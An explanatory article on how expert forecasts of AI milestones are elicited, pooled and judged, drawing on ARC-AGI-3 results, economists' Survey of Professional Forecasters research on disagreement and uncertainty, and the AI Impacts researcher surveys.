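# Expert forecasts of AI milestones: how they are elicited and pooled, and whether disagreement signals risk

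## What a milestone forecast is, and what disagreement can mean

A milestone forecast predicts when an artificial intelligence (AI) system will pass a stated threshold, or how likely it is that one will do so by a given date. The threshold may be as narrow as a score on one test or as broad as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Survey researchers ask AI scientists, economists and experienced forecasters for these predictions, and the answers differ widely. Some people who work on AI expect AGI within a few years, while others expect it decades from now or never.

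Forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which was drafted mainly by language models and checked by human researchers, attributes some of the disagreement to differing definitions of AGI. It also concludes that a good deal of disagreement remains when people use the same definition and have the same information, even if they have similar training and work in the same organisation.

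Disagreement among forecasters may mean that their forecasts are unreliable, that something dangerous is coming, or very little. Economists have worked on a similar question for decades, using forecasts of growth and inflation, and much of the available method comes from them. Whether it applies to AI milestones depends on how much a milestone resembles GDP.

A milestone differs in some ways from GDP growth, which statisticians measure every period and which usually changes by small amounts. A forecaster who predicts growth of 2.0 percent when the actual figure is 2.4 learns of the 0.4-point error within months and soon gets another try. A milestone is a threshold that an AI system either has or has not passed by a given date. It happens at most once, and for years beforehand no outcome shows whether a forecast of 2035 or one of 2060 is closer. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved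 forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Whoever writes a milestone question must also supply a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened.

### Three things people call "discontinuous"

A milestone is a yes-or-no threshold that people choose, and progress towards it can be fairly steady. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, looked at the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no large break in the trend, even though programs went from losing to the world champion to beating him over those years.

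AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to measure a real jump. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from extrapolation, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive.

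How far ahead of its trend a step appears depends on the curve drawn through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. So AI Impacts also judged whether each step clearly departed from a well-established trend. Twelve of the 38 trends it examined contained at least one step that was both large and a clear departure. The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so this share is not a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for expecting an unusually large jump in AI convincing, and treats the question as open.

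People also use "discontinuous" to mean a regime change, a lasting shift in the rate of progress. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. A regime change is hard for a forecaster to identify at first because its first observation looks just like a one-off jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses a rule of thumb, keeping the old trend after one surprising step and starting a new one after two in a row.

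If progress toward a threshold is steady, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate a date. If progress jumps, the forecaster has little to use except base rates. After a regime change, the old trend is misleading, but forecasters can use the new one after a few more observations.

### A fast rise: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

These cases can be hard to tell apart as they happen. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026 with a paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reported that humans could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

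Scores then rose from under 8 percent to over 60 in eight weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent on 9 July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 2 September, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes as part of a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do. For lack of time, ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at its "High" level of reasoning effort, but Astra scored 54.8 percent at its own "high" level.

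Opus 5's 22-point gain was not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, which requires a jump worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Between late March and 9 July, the top score had risen by roughly half a point a week. At that rate the gain would have taken about 45 weeks, but it took two. That put it about ten months ahead of the trend, which is far short of ten years but enough to shock anyone whose forecast depended on the score. If July's pace is treated as the new trend instead, extending it to 2 September gives about 90 percent, and Astra's 62.7 looks slow by comparison.

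The steep rise in scores probably owes more to the number of games that models could work out at all than to the scoring formula, though the formula might account for some of the steepness. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays with about human efficiency, so the pattern for each game is closer to all or nothing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, capped at 100 percent. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 percent, one that needs five times as many gets 4 percent, and one that needs twice as many gets 25 percent. Under this formula, steady gains in efficiency would produce a long flat stretch followed by a surge.

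The same benchmark shows why resolution criteria need care. Suppose forecasters were asked in June whether an AI system would score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and controls what the model can carry forward from one step to the next, and the Standard one is the same for every company's models. ARC Prize also ran Astra on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and there it scored 99.9 percent. On 2 September, the answer to the June question was therefore yes or no depending on the harness, which the question's author might never have thought to specify. By late November, ARC Prize had listed four newer systems above 97 percent without naming the harness, so those scores cannot extend the July-to-September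 series either.

### The forms an answer can take

A questioner can ask for a milestone forecast in several forms. The simplest is a point forecast, a single date such as 2040, which doesn't show whether the forecaster would be surprised if the milestone were reached by 2035. Quantiles give more information, because the forecaster names the years by which the milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having been reached. The questioner can also fix the year and ask for the probability, as in "How likely is this by 2030?"

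All of these are readings from the cumulative distribution F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. A fixed-year question asks for a value such as F(2030), while a quantile question asks for the t at which F(t) reaches a given probability, such as 0.5 for the median. A forecaster who draws the whole curve answers every question of both kinds, but a single reading leaves the rest of the curve open. For example, "20 percent by 2030" is compatible with a median of 2034 or of 2080. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years with the definition held fixed, even though in principle it should not matter which kind of question one asks.

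The curve need not reach 1. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the event never happens, their F levels off at 0.8. Their forecast still has a median date but no finite mean date, so the usual formulas for averages and variances can't be applied to the dates.

Calibration is one standard way to judge probabilities once events have resolved. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20 percent of the events to which she gave a 20 percent chance happen, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. Checking this takes many resolved questions. Calibration also doesn't reward probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, since a forecaster who always gives the correct long-run frequency is well calibrated too.

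The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

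### Individual uncertainty and disagreement

Individual uncertainty is the spread of one forecaster's probability distribution. Disagreement is the spread between forecasters' central estimates, or between the probabilities they state. People routinely substitute one for the other, and a short derivation shows how they are related.

Take N forecasters of some quantity, where forecaster i has a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Choose a forecaster at random, then draw a value x from that person's distribution. Averaging the distributions in this way is one of several methods of pooling forecasts. The distance of x from the overall mean μ̄ has two parts, (x − μᵢ) and (μᵢ − μ̄). Square the sum and average it. The cross term vanishes, because each forecaster's draws average out to μᵢ, which leaves

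total variance = average of the σᵢ² + average of the (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The total variance equals the average of the individual variances, which measures individual uncertainty, plus the variance of the individual means, which measures disagreement.

Suppose Ada and Ben are forecasting next year's growth. Ada expects 1 percent, Ben expects 3 percent, and each forecast has a standard deviation of one point. Their average individual variance is 1. Their means each lie one point from the overall mean of 2, so disagreement is also 1 and the total variance is 2. If both instead expected 2 percent, each with a variance of 2, the total would still be 2 but disagreement would be zero. A survey that collected only point forecasts would show disagreement in the first case and consensus in the second, even though total uncertainty is the same.

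The identity also holds for a milestone when it is applied to the yes-or-no outcome at a fixed date. For a forecaster who gives probability p, the variance of that outcome is p(1 − p). If Ada gives a 10 percent chance that the milestone is reached by 2030 and Ben gives 50 percent, their individual variances are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. Each probability is 0.2 from their mean of 0.3, so disagreement adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.21.

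But 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, and it would be the same if both had said 30 percent. Total uncertainty about GDP growth rises when Ada and Ben move apart and keep their individual spreads. For a yes-or-no event, however, if they move apart and keep the same average probability, the total stays the same, but more of it is disagreement and less is individual doubt. In the extreme case, one says 0 and the other says 1, so each is certain and all the variance is disagreement.

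The date someone forecasts for a milestone depends on how fast they expect progress to be, so a modest disagreement about the rate can look dramatic when expressed as dates. Suppose a measure stands at 40 and the milestone is 100. Someone who expects five points a year will predict twelve years, and someone who expects three will predict twenty.

This arithmetic describes what the forecasters believe. It can't show whether they are right, and it leaves out common error, the part of their error that they all share.

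### Error risk and harm risk

In the claim that disagreement signals risk, "risk" can mean error risk, the chance that the forecast is badly wrong, or harm risk, the chance that something harmful happens. Anyone who projected ARC-AGI-3 scores in early July from the pace of the spring was soon badly wrong, but a model's improvement at small games harmed nobody. If every expert gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, they don't disagree at all, yet they put the harm risk at 10 percent. If half of them then move to 1 percent and half to 19, they disagree, but their average is still 10 percent.

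An argument that expert disagreement means we are in danger needs two inferences. The first is that disagreement implies error, which we can check wherever enough forecasts have resolved. The second is that error leads to harm, which depends on the direction of the error and on what people did in the meantime. A regulator who prepares for a milestone in 2045 has no safeguards ready if it arrives in 2030, whereas the reverse error means the regulator has spent money early.

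Disagreement about dates can make the risk of harm look higher or lower, depending on when safeguards will be ready. Suppose they will be ready in 2035. If all the experts expect a dangerous system in 2040, their forecast implies that the safeguards will come first. If half say 2030 and half say 2050, and both halves deserve equal trust, there is an even chance that the system comes first, so the disagreement makes the risk look higher. If the safeguards will instead be ready in 2045, the united forecast implies that the system will certainly come first, while the divided one still implies an even chance, so the disagreement makes the risk look lower.

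## The Survey of Professional Forecasters: disagreement about growth and inflation

Much of what economists know about disagreement among forecasters comes from the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which began in 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia describes it as the oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts in the United States. The bank took it over in 1990 from the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

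The panelists forecast the economy for a living, at banks, consultancies, universities and large companies. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that staff send out the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of GDP for the quarter just ended, so everyone starts from the same figure. Panelists have about ten days to reply, and the results come out about three days later. The bank publishes each person's answers under an identification number instead of a name, so researchers can compare individual forecasts with what happened.

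### Point forecasts and histograms

Panelists give a point forecast, such as growth of 2.5 percent, for each of many quantities. For some of these they also fill in a histogram, spreading 100 percent of probability across ranges set by the questionnaire. In *Introducing*, a guide to the survey, Croushore (1993) says these answers reflect how uncertain each respondent is. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32 respondents. Their median forecast was growth at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in that quarter and 2.3 percent in the next, and they spread their probabilities over 11 ranges for growth in each year from 2026 to 2029.

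A histogram gives a direct measure of individual uncertainty. Suppose a panelist puts 25 percent on a range centred on 1 percent growth, 50 percent on a range centred on 2, and 25 percent on a range centred on 3. If we place each range's probability at its midpoint, her mean is 2 and her variance is 0.25 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.5. If another panelist puts everything on the middle range, his mean is also 2 but his variance is zero. Researchers can also fit a smooth curve to each histogram, but the choice of method hardly matters. Binder, McElroy and Sheng tried both in an unfinished draft, *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, using the European Central Bank's version of the survey, which about 60 forecasters answer each quarter. The two sets of variances had a correlation of about 0.99.

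Most surveys collect only point forecasts, so economists came to use the spread of those forecasts as a proxy for uncertainty. Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros tested this proxy in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987) by comparing the spread of the point forecasts with the average width of the histograms. They found that the spread tended to understate the uncertainty.

*What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reproduces the diagram that Zarnowitz and Lambros used to explain why forecasters can disagree little even when they are uncertain. If two forecasters expect nearly the same value, their disagreement is small whether their probability curves are narrow or wide.

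### Splitting the error

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, worked out what the spread leaves out. Let A be the outcome and Fᵢ the forecast of person i. They split the person's error into two parts:

A − Fᵢ = λ + εᵢ

Here λ is the common error, which comes from events after the forecasts are made that no forecaster foresaw, such as a banking crisis. The individual error, εᵢ, comes from forecaster i's own model, judgement and reading of the data. The derivation assumes that both errors average zero over many forecasts, and that each forecaster's individual error is unrelated to λ and to other forecasters' individual errors.

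To find the typical size of the error, square it:

(λ + εᵢ)² = λ² + 2λεᵢ + εᵢ²

The middle term averages out to zero because the two parts are unrelated. The expected squared error of person i is therefore σ_λ² + σᵢ², the variance of the common error plus the variance of her individual error. Averaging over the panel gives the uncertainty of a typical forecaster:

U = σ_λ² + average of the σᵢ²

A forecaster who knows how wrong she tends to be will draw a histogram with a variance of σ_λ² + σᵢ², so the average variance of the histograms ought to equal U. (The total variance in the previous section is larger, because it also includes disagreement.)

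Now take the spread of the forecasts. Rearranging the first equation gives Fᵢ = A − λ − εᵢ. The outcome and the common error are the same for everybody, so they cancel when we subtract the panel's average forecast F̄:

Fᵢ − F̄ = −(εᵢ − ε̄)

Disagreement, D, is the average of the squares of these differences, and it contains no trace of λ. Its expected value is (1 − 1/N) times the average of the σᵢ², where N is the number of forecasters. With 32 panelists that factor is 0.97, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. Substituting D into the expression for U gives Lahiri and Sheng's result:

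U ≈ D + σ_λ²

Uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of the common error.

A related formula holds exactly for any single outcome and needs no assumptions about the errors:

average of the (A − Fᵢ)² = (A − F̄)² + D

If five forecasters predict growth of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 percent, the mean of their forecasts is 2.0 and the variance is 0.02. If growth is 2.1 percent, the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and disagreement accounts for two-thirds of it. If growth is −2 percent, the same forecasts all miss by about 4 points. The average squared error is 16 + 0.02 = 16.02, and disagreement accounts for about a tenth of 1 percent of it.

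The assumption that individual errors are unrelated may not hold. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) acknowledge in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* that groups of forecasters may use similar models or make similar judgements. If the whole panel relies on the same bad model, the resulting mistake is part of the common error, even though a better forecaster could have avoided it. So a large common error may mean that the event was unforeseeable, or just that everybody made the same mistake.

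A panel's uncertainty can be reported for the average forecast or for an individual forecaster. Averaging the forecasts cancels most of the individual errors, so with a large panel the typical error of the average forecast shrinks towards σ_λ. Lahiri and colleagues argue that a policymaker who consults a panel should instead consider the uncertainty of a forecaster picked at random, which includes disagreement. They criticise a benchmark used by the Federal Reserve's policy committee, which averages the forecasters' typical errors. If one forecaster's typical error is 1 point and another's is 3, that method gives 2, whereas averaging the squares and taking the root gives √5, or about 2.2. Using data from the US survey and from a survey of consumers, they found such differences to be statistically significant at several horizons.

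### Calm periods, crises and long horizons

Lahiri and Sheng's formula implies that disagreement (D) and uncertainty (U) rise and fall together if σ_λ², the variance of shocks common to all forecasters, stays the same from year to year, although D is always too low. If σ_λ² changes sharply, as it does when the economy enters a crisis, U can rise while D stays the same.

The forecast horizon also matters. A forecast of this year's growth made in November leaves little time for surprises, but one made two years ahead can be upset by any shock in between. Suppose disagreement is 0.2 at both horizons, and the variance of the common error is 0.1 at the short horizon and 1.8 at the long one. Disagreement then makes up two-thirds of the uncertainty at the short horizon but only a tenth at the long one. Lahiri and Sheng found support for both predictions in the histograms of the US survey.

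European data give the idea less support. A Liberty Street Economics post compared disagreement among one-year-ahead inflation forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey with the average width of the forecasters' histograms, from 1999 to 2013. The histograms widened from mid-2007, and at the end of the period they were still nearly 50 percent wider than before the crisis. Disagreement spiked during the crisis and then fell back to roughly its old range. The correlation between disagreement and histogram width was essentially zero. For growth, unemployment and other horizons, most of the correlations were positive but weak. The post cites studies of the British and American surveys that reached similar conclusions.

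When the bloggers used only the years before the crisis, the correlation turned negative. This seems to count against Lahiri and Sheng, since disagreement should track uncertainty best in calm periods. Perhaps neither measure moved enough in those years for the correlation to be informative. The histograms may also reflect people's habits, not just the state of the economy. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, found that the uncertainty respondents express differs a lot from person to person and persists over time.

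A reader of the New York Fed's post objected that American data for roughly the same years look different, and pointed to a chart by the economist Nicholas Bloom in which disagreement seems to track uncertainty fairly well. The bloggers hadn't computed their measures for the US survey after 2002, but they replied that part of any such match would come from the survey's design. Its histograms cover calendar years, so as a year goes on, panelists learn more of the data that will determine its growth rate. Their histograms get narrower and their forecasts move closer together. When all four quarters are included, uncertainty and disagreement therefore fall together every year, whatever the true relationship between them. Comparing each quarter only with the same quarter in other years avoids this problem.

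The European survey avoids this problem for its shorter forecasts by setting them one and two years ahead of the latest data. It also includes forecasts about five years ahead. Binder and colleagues found that average uncertainty nearly always rises with the horizon, while disagreement may rise, fall or do both. In the third quarter of 2009, the variance of the growth forecasts was 0.61 at one year and only 0.07 at five years. Most forecasters expected growth to return to around 1.8 percent in the long run, and they could agree on that even though they knew no better than usual what would happen in 2014. Binder and colleagues also tried to predict each five-year measure from the one-year and two-year measures. For growth, the shorter-horizon measures explained 85 percent of the variation in five-year uncertainty and 5 percent of the variation in five-year disagreement.

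The histograms can seriously understate uncertainty. In the fourth quarter of 2008, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the average one-year forecast for euro-area growth in the same data was 1.2 percent. The outcome was −5.5 percent. The average variance of the histograms was 0.3, a standard deviation of about half a point, so the error of 6.7 points was about twelve standard deviations. The histograms widened only once the recession was well under way, and they stayed wide after the errors had shrunk again. Asking for a full distribution is better than asking for a single number, but the distribution still leaves out shared errors that forecasters don't imagine.

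### Whether a wide spread comes before bad outcomes

Recessions harm people, so economists can test for the risk of harm as well as the risk of forecast error. The harm and large errors tend to coincide. FXStreet's *US* (2022), an analysis of the US survey's record, found that errors in its growth forecasts since 1968 have been significantly larger during recessions than at other times, and mostly too optimistic, even for the next quarter. However, disagreement is useful as a warning only if it widens before a recession.

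Rüdiger Bachmann, Steffen Elstner and Eric Sims tested this with companies instead of professional forecasters. Their paper *Uncertainty and Economic Activity* (2013) uses a monthly survey by the German research institute ifo, in which manufacturers say whether they expect their production to rise, stay the same or fall over the next three months. The paper codes these answers as 1, 0 and −1 and uses their standard deviation to measure disagreement. If everyone expects a fall, the measure is 0. If a fifth expect a rise, a fifth expect a fall and the rest expect no change, it is 0.63. If the companies split evenly between rise and fall, it is 1, the maximum.

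The authors then compared the companies' expectations with what they later reported. The companies' errors were more dispersed when they had disagreed more, which the authors took as support for using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. Production fell after an unexpected increase in disagreement. The fall faded fairly quickly in Germany but lasted longer in US data from a Philadelphia Fed business survey.

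This is probably the best evidence that disagreement is a warning sign, but it has limits. The dispersion of errors measures only how much companies' errors differed, so any error they all shared cancels out, as it does in the spread of the forecasts. Each company was also forecasting its own production, so some of the disagreement reflects differences in the conditions they faced. The timing doesn't establish causation either, since bad news can make companies disagree and cut production at the same time.

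In *Does Disagreement Amongst Forecasters Have Predictive Value?* (2015), Rianne Legerstee and Philip Hans Franses tested whether disagreement improves forecasts of the economy. They started with models that already contained the average or median survey forecast and past values of the variable being forecast, then added several measures of disagreement. Some models were simple linear ones, and others were regime-switching models, in which the economy moves between states such as calm and turbulent. In some of the regime-switching models, the probability of moving can change over time. Legerstee and Franses made forecasts using only the data available at each date and compared their accuracy.

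Disagreement improved forecasts when it was added to the regime-switching models. This fits the idea that forecasters start to diverge when an old pattern is breaking down. But a change of regime can be for the better, so disagreement that signals a change doesn't necessarily signal harm. The models also estimate from history what the regimes look like and how often the economy switches between them, so they have no data on a regime that has never occurred.

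*Vulnerable Growth* (2019), by Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone, is the best-known work on the risk of very bad growth. It predicts the distribution of later US growth from current growth and an index of financial conditions, which combines measures such as borrowing costs and market volatility. It does not use disagreement among forecasters. Its method, quantile regression, separately estimates different points of the distribution, such as the median and the growth rate that the economy has only a 5 percent chance of falling below. When financial conditions tighten, the lower points drop sharply and the upper ones barely move, so the outlook becomes both worse and more uncertain.

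Other economists doubt that this would have worked as a warning. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues studied 13 advanced economies and found no financial or economic variable that robustly and precisely predicted the tails of the growth distribution. They concluded that such data provide some information about average growth but very little about the rest of the distribution.

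Recent work with the US survey has also not used disagreement among forecasters. In *Multivariate Economic Tail Risk and Scenario Analysis*, Schick and Opschoor (2026) forecast the joint risk of bad outcomes for growth, inflation and unemployment. They centred the predicted distribution on the survey's consensus forecasts and set its width with a GARCH-type model, in which large recent errors raise the expected size of the next ones. Adding the consensus made the predicted distributions significantly more accurate. Lahiri and Sheng also recommend using GARCH-type models to estimate the variance of the common error from past errors.

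Based on these tests, disagreement has some value as a sign of change in an economy that researchers have observed through many business cycles. The tests don't justify treating a wide spread as a sign of coming harm, and they give even less support for treating a narrow spread as a sign of safety. Timing is also a problem. The one-year spread in euro-area growth forecasts reached 0.61 in the third quarter of 2009, three quarters after the panel made its worst forecast.

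### The anxious index

Since the survey began, panelists have also forecast a yes-or-no outcome by giving the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The average probability for the quarter after the survey is nicknamed the "anxious index", a name the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* traces to a 2002 *New York Times* article. The index is a linear pool, a pooled forecast made by averaging probabilities.

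The question is about a fall in GDP rather than a recession, which makes it much easier to resolve because GDP is a published number. In the United States, a committee of the NBER decides when a recession has begun by looking at income, employment, production and sales as well as GDP, often months after it began. The Philadelphia Fed's *Are We in a Recession?* notes that the committee did not announce one recession until December 2008, and that the four before it were already five to nine months old when announced. Statisticians also revise GDP figures, so a researcher has to choose which version to use.

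The index often rises just before a recession. It stood at 32 percent in February 2001, and the NBER later dated the start of a recession to March. By the second quarter of 2002 it had dropped to 14 percent as the economy improved. It can also reach high levels without a recession following. The investment newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, which doubted the recession would come, reported in *The Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever* that the index reached 47.2 percent in the last quarter of 2022. My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market’s ‘Great Freeze’* reports that economists' average probability of a recession climbed as high as 65 percent while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and that no recession followed. One such miss doesn't prove the forecasts were bad, since events with a probability of 47 percent fail to happen more than half the time. In the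 survey for the third quarter of 2026 the index was 20 percent.

Judging whether the probabilities are accurate takes a long record. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lahiri and Wang (2006) examined the survey's average probabilities of a fall in GDP from late 1968 to mid-2004. GDP fell in 20 of those quarters (14 percent), in six episodes. Lahiri and Wang scored the forecasts against the revised figures published each July, and got nearly the same results with the figures available 30 days after the quarter ended.

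The forecasts passed the study's calibration tests at every horizon, and those for four quarters ahead did best on one of the tests. Their Brier score was 0.127, slightly worse than the score of about 0.12 (0.14 × 0.86) from forecasting 14 percent every quarter. Always forecasting 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

Lahiri and Wang therefore computed a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the panel's Brier score to the score of that constant 14 percent forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the constant gets 0. They also compared the probabilities panelists gave before quarters when GDP fell with those given before other quarters.

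| Quarter forecast | Average probability when GDP fell | Average probability when GDP did not fall | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 56% | 14% | 0.36 |
| One ahead | 38% | 16% | 0.19 |
| Two ahead | 26% | 17% | 0.05 |
| Three ahead | 19% | 17% | −0.002 |
| Four ahead | 18% | 18% | −0.05 |

Four quarters ahead, the panel gave the same average probability of a fall in GDP whether or not one was coming. These forecasts passed the calibration test because they stayed near the long-run frequency of falls, but they were useless for telling a bad quarter from a good one. The average probability three or four quarters ahead never rose much above 30 percent, while for the current quarter it reached about 80 percent. Catching 90 percent of the falls that far ahead would have meant so many false alarms that Lahiri and Wang call the forecasts unusable in practice.

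The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody in 1968 knew that GDP would fall in 14 percent of quarters over the next 36 years, but it is still a low bar for professionals. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies* (Lahiri and Wang, 2012), a later version of the study, finds significant skill up to two quarters ahead. Its assessment of calibration is harsher, and it finds calibration lacking even in those forecasts. Panelists also appear too gloomy overall. *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index* (Liow) reports that the index has averaged 19 percent over its history, while GDP fell in 14 percent of quarters.

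Better pooling might help somewhat. Lahiri and Wang cite a 1996 study by Graham, which found that for nine of the survey's forecasters, methods that allowed for the correlation between forecasts did better than a simple average. If two panelists always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information, but a simple average still gives both full weight. However, a researcher needs a record of panelists' past errors to find out which of them make the same mistakes.

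### Repeated outcomes

The same requirement applies to the common error. A researcher can compute D from one survey, but estimating σ_λ² requires averaging the squared error of the average forecast over many periods.

The estimated variance can depend heavily on a few bad periods. Suppose the average forecast misses by half a point in 19 quarters and by 4 points in the twentieth. The estimated variance is (19 × 0.25 + 16)/20, or about 1.04. If the data had ended one quarter earlier, it would have been 0.25. Even if errors follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme misses very rare, the standard error of an estimate from 20 independent outcomes is about 32 percent of the true variance. With 100 outcomes, it is about 14 percent.

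Quarterly surveys also supply fewer independent outcomes than the number of surveys suggests. Two forecasts of growth over the coming year, made one quarter apart, share three of their four quarters. A crisis in those three quarters makes both forecasts inaccurate, so the second error adds little information.

Lahiri and Wang could work out which horizons of the anxious index had skill and which had none, even though it forecasts a yes-or-no event, like an AI milestone. GDP either falls or doesn't fall each quarter, which gave them 143 outcomes, though the falls came in only six episodes. An AI milestone supplies at most one forecast error, which is not enough to estimate a variance.

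Forecasters could try to get around this by treating many different AI milestones as repetitions of the same experiment. That helps only if the errors are fairly independent. They may not be, because a surprise in the general pace of progress would shift all the dates in the same direction. Suppose the errors on ten milestones are normally distributed with the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Once all ten have resolved, a researcher would learn about as much about that variance as from 1.2 independent outcomes.

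## The AI Impacts surveys: asking researchers for dates

Many AI researchers predict milestones only when someone surveys them, whereas the Philadelphia Fed surveys economic forecasters every quarter. AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts' paper on the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the survey as the largest and longest-running of its kind.

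The best-known question in the surveys is when machines will outperform humans at every task. In 2016 the pooled forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061. In the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, the date was 2042. This shift may not mean that researchers changed their minds, because changing the question's wording or the averaging method can move the date at least as much.

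### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts surveys researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and asked almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The figures for the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

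For each survey, the table gives the year by which the pooled forecast put a 50 percent chance on machines outperforming humans at every task, and the corresponding year for machines being able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
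| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Most invited researchers do not take part. In 2023, 15 percent of about 20,000 did. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10 percent. It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent. The same analysis would predict a rate of around 10 percent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

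A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't reply would have answered differently. AI Impacts pays respondents (Grace mentions $50 each) and describes the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning the questions about AI catastrophe, so that people worried about catastrophe have no special reason to take part. It also compared respondents with non-respondents. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely as average to reply. In each of the first three surveys, they expected machines to outperform humans significantly sooner than researchers who took their first degree in North America did. A representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

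Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. If these researchers share their bosses' expectations of fast progress, their absence also makes the dates later. But Sarma and colleagues warn that a survey of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

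### A year or a probability

The survey asks for dates in two formats, and each respondent gets the same format throughout. Half get fixed-probability questions, which ask how many years it will take for the chance that a milestone has been met to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half get fixed-year questions, which ask how likely the milestone is to be met within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

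In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from the fixed-probability group and 34 years from the fixed-year group for a 50 percent chance that machines outperform humans at every task. The two formats ought to give the same answer, because both elicit points on the same curve, F(t).

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the raw answers to the every-task question before any curve-fitting:

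| Question | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

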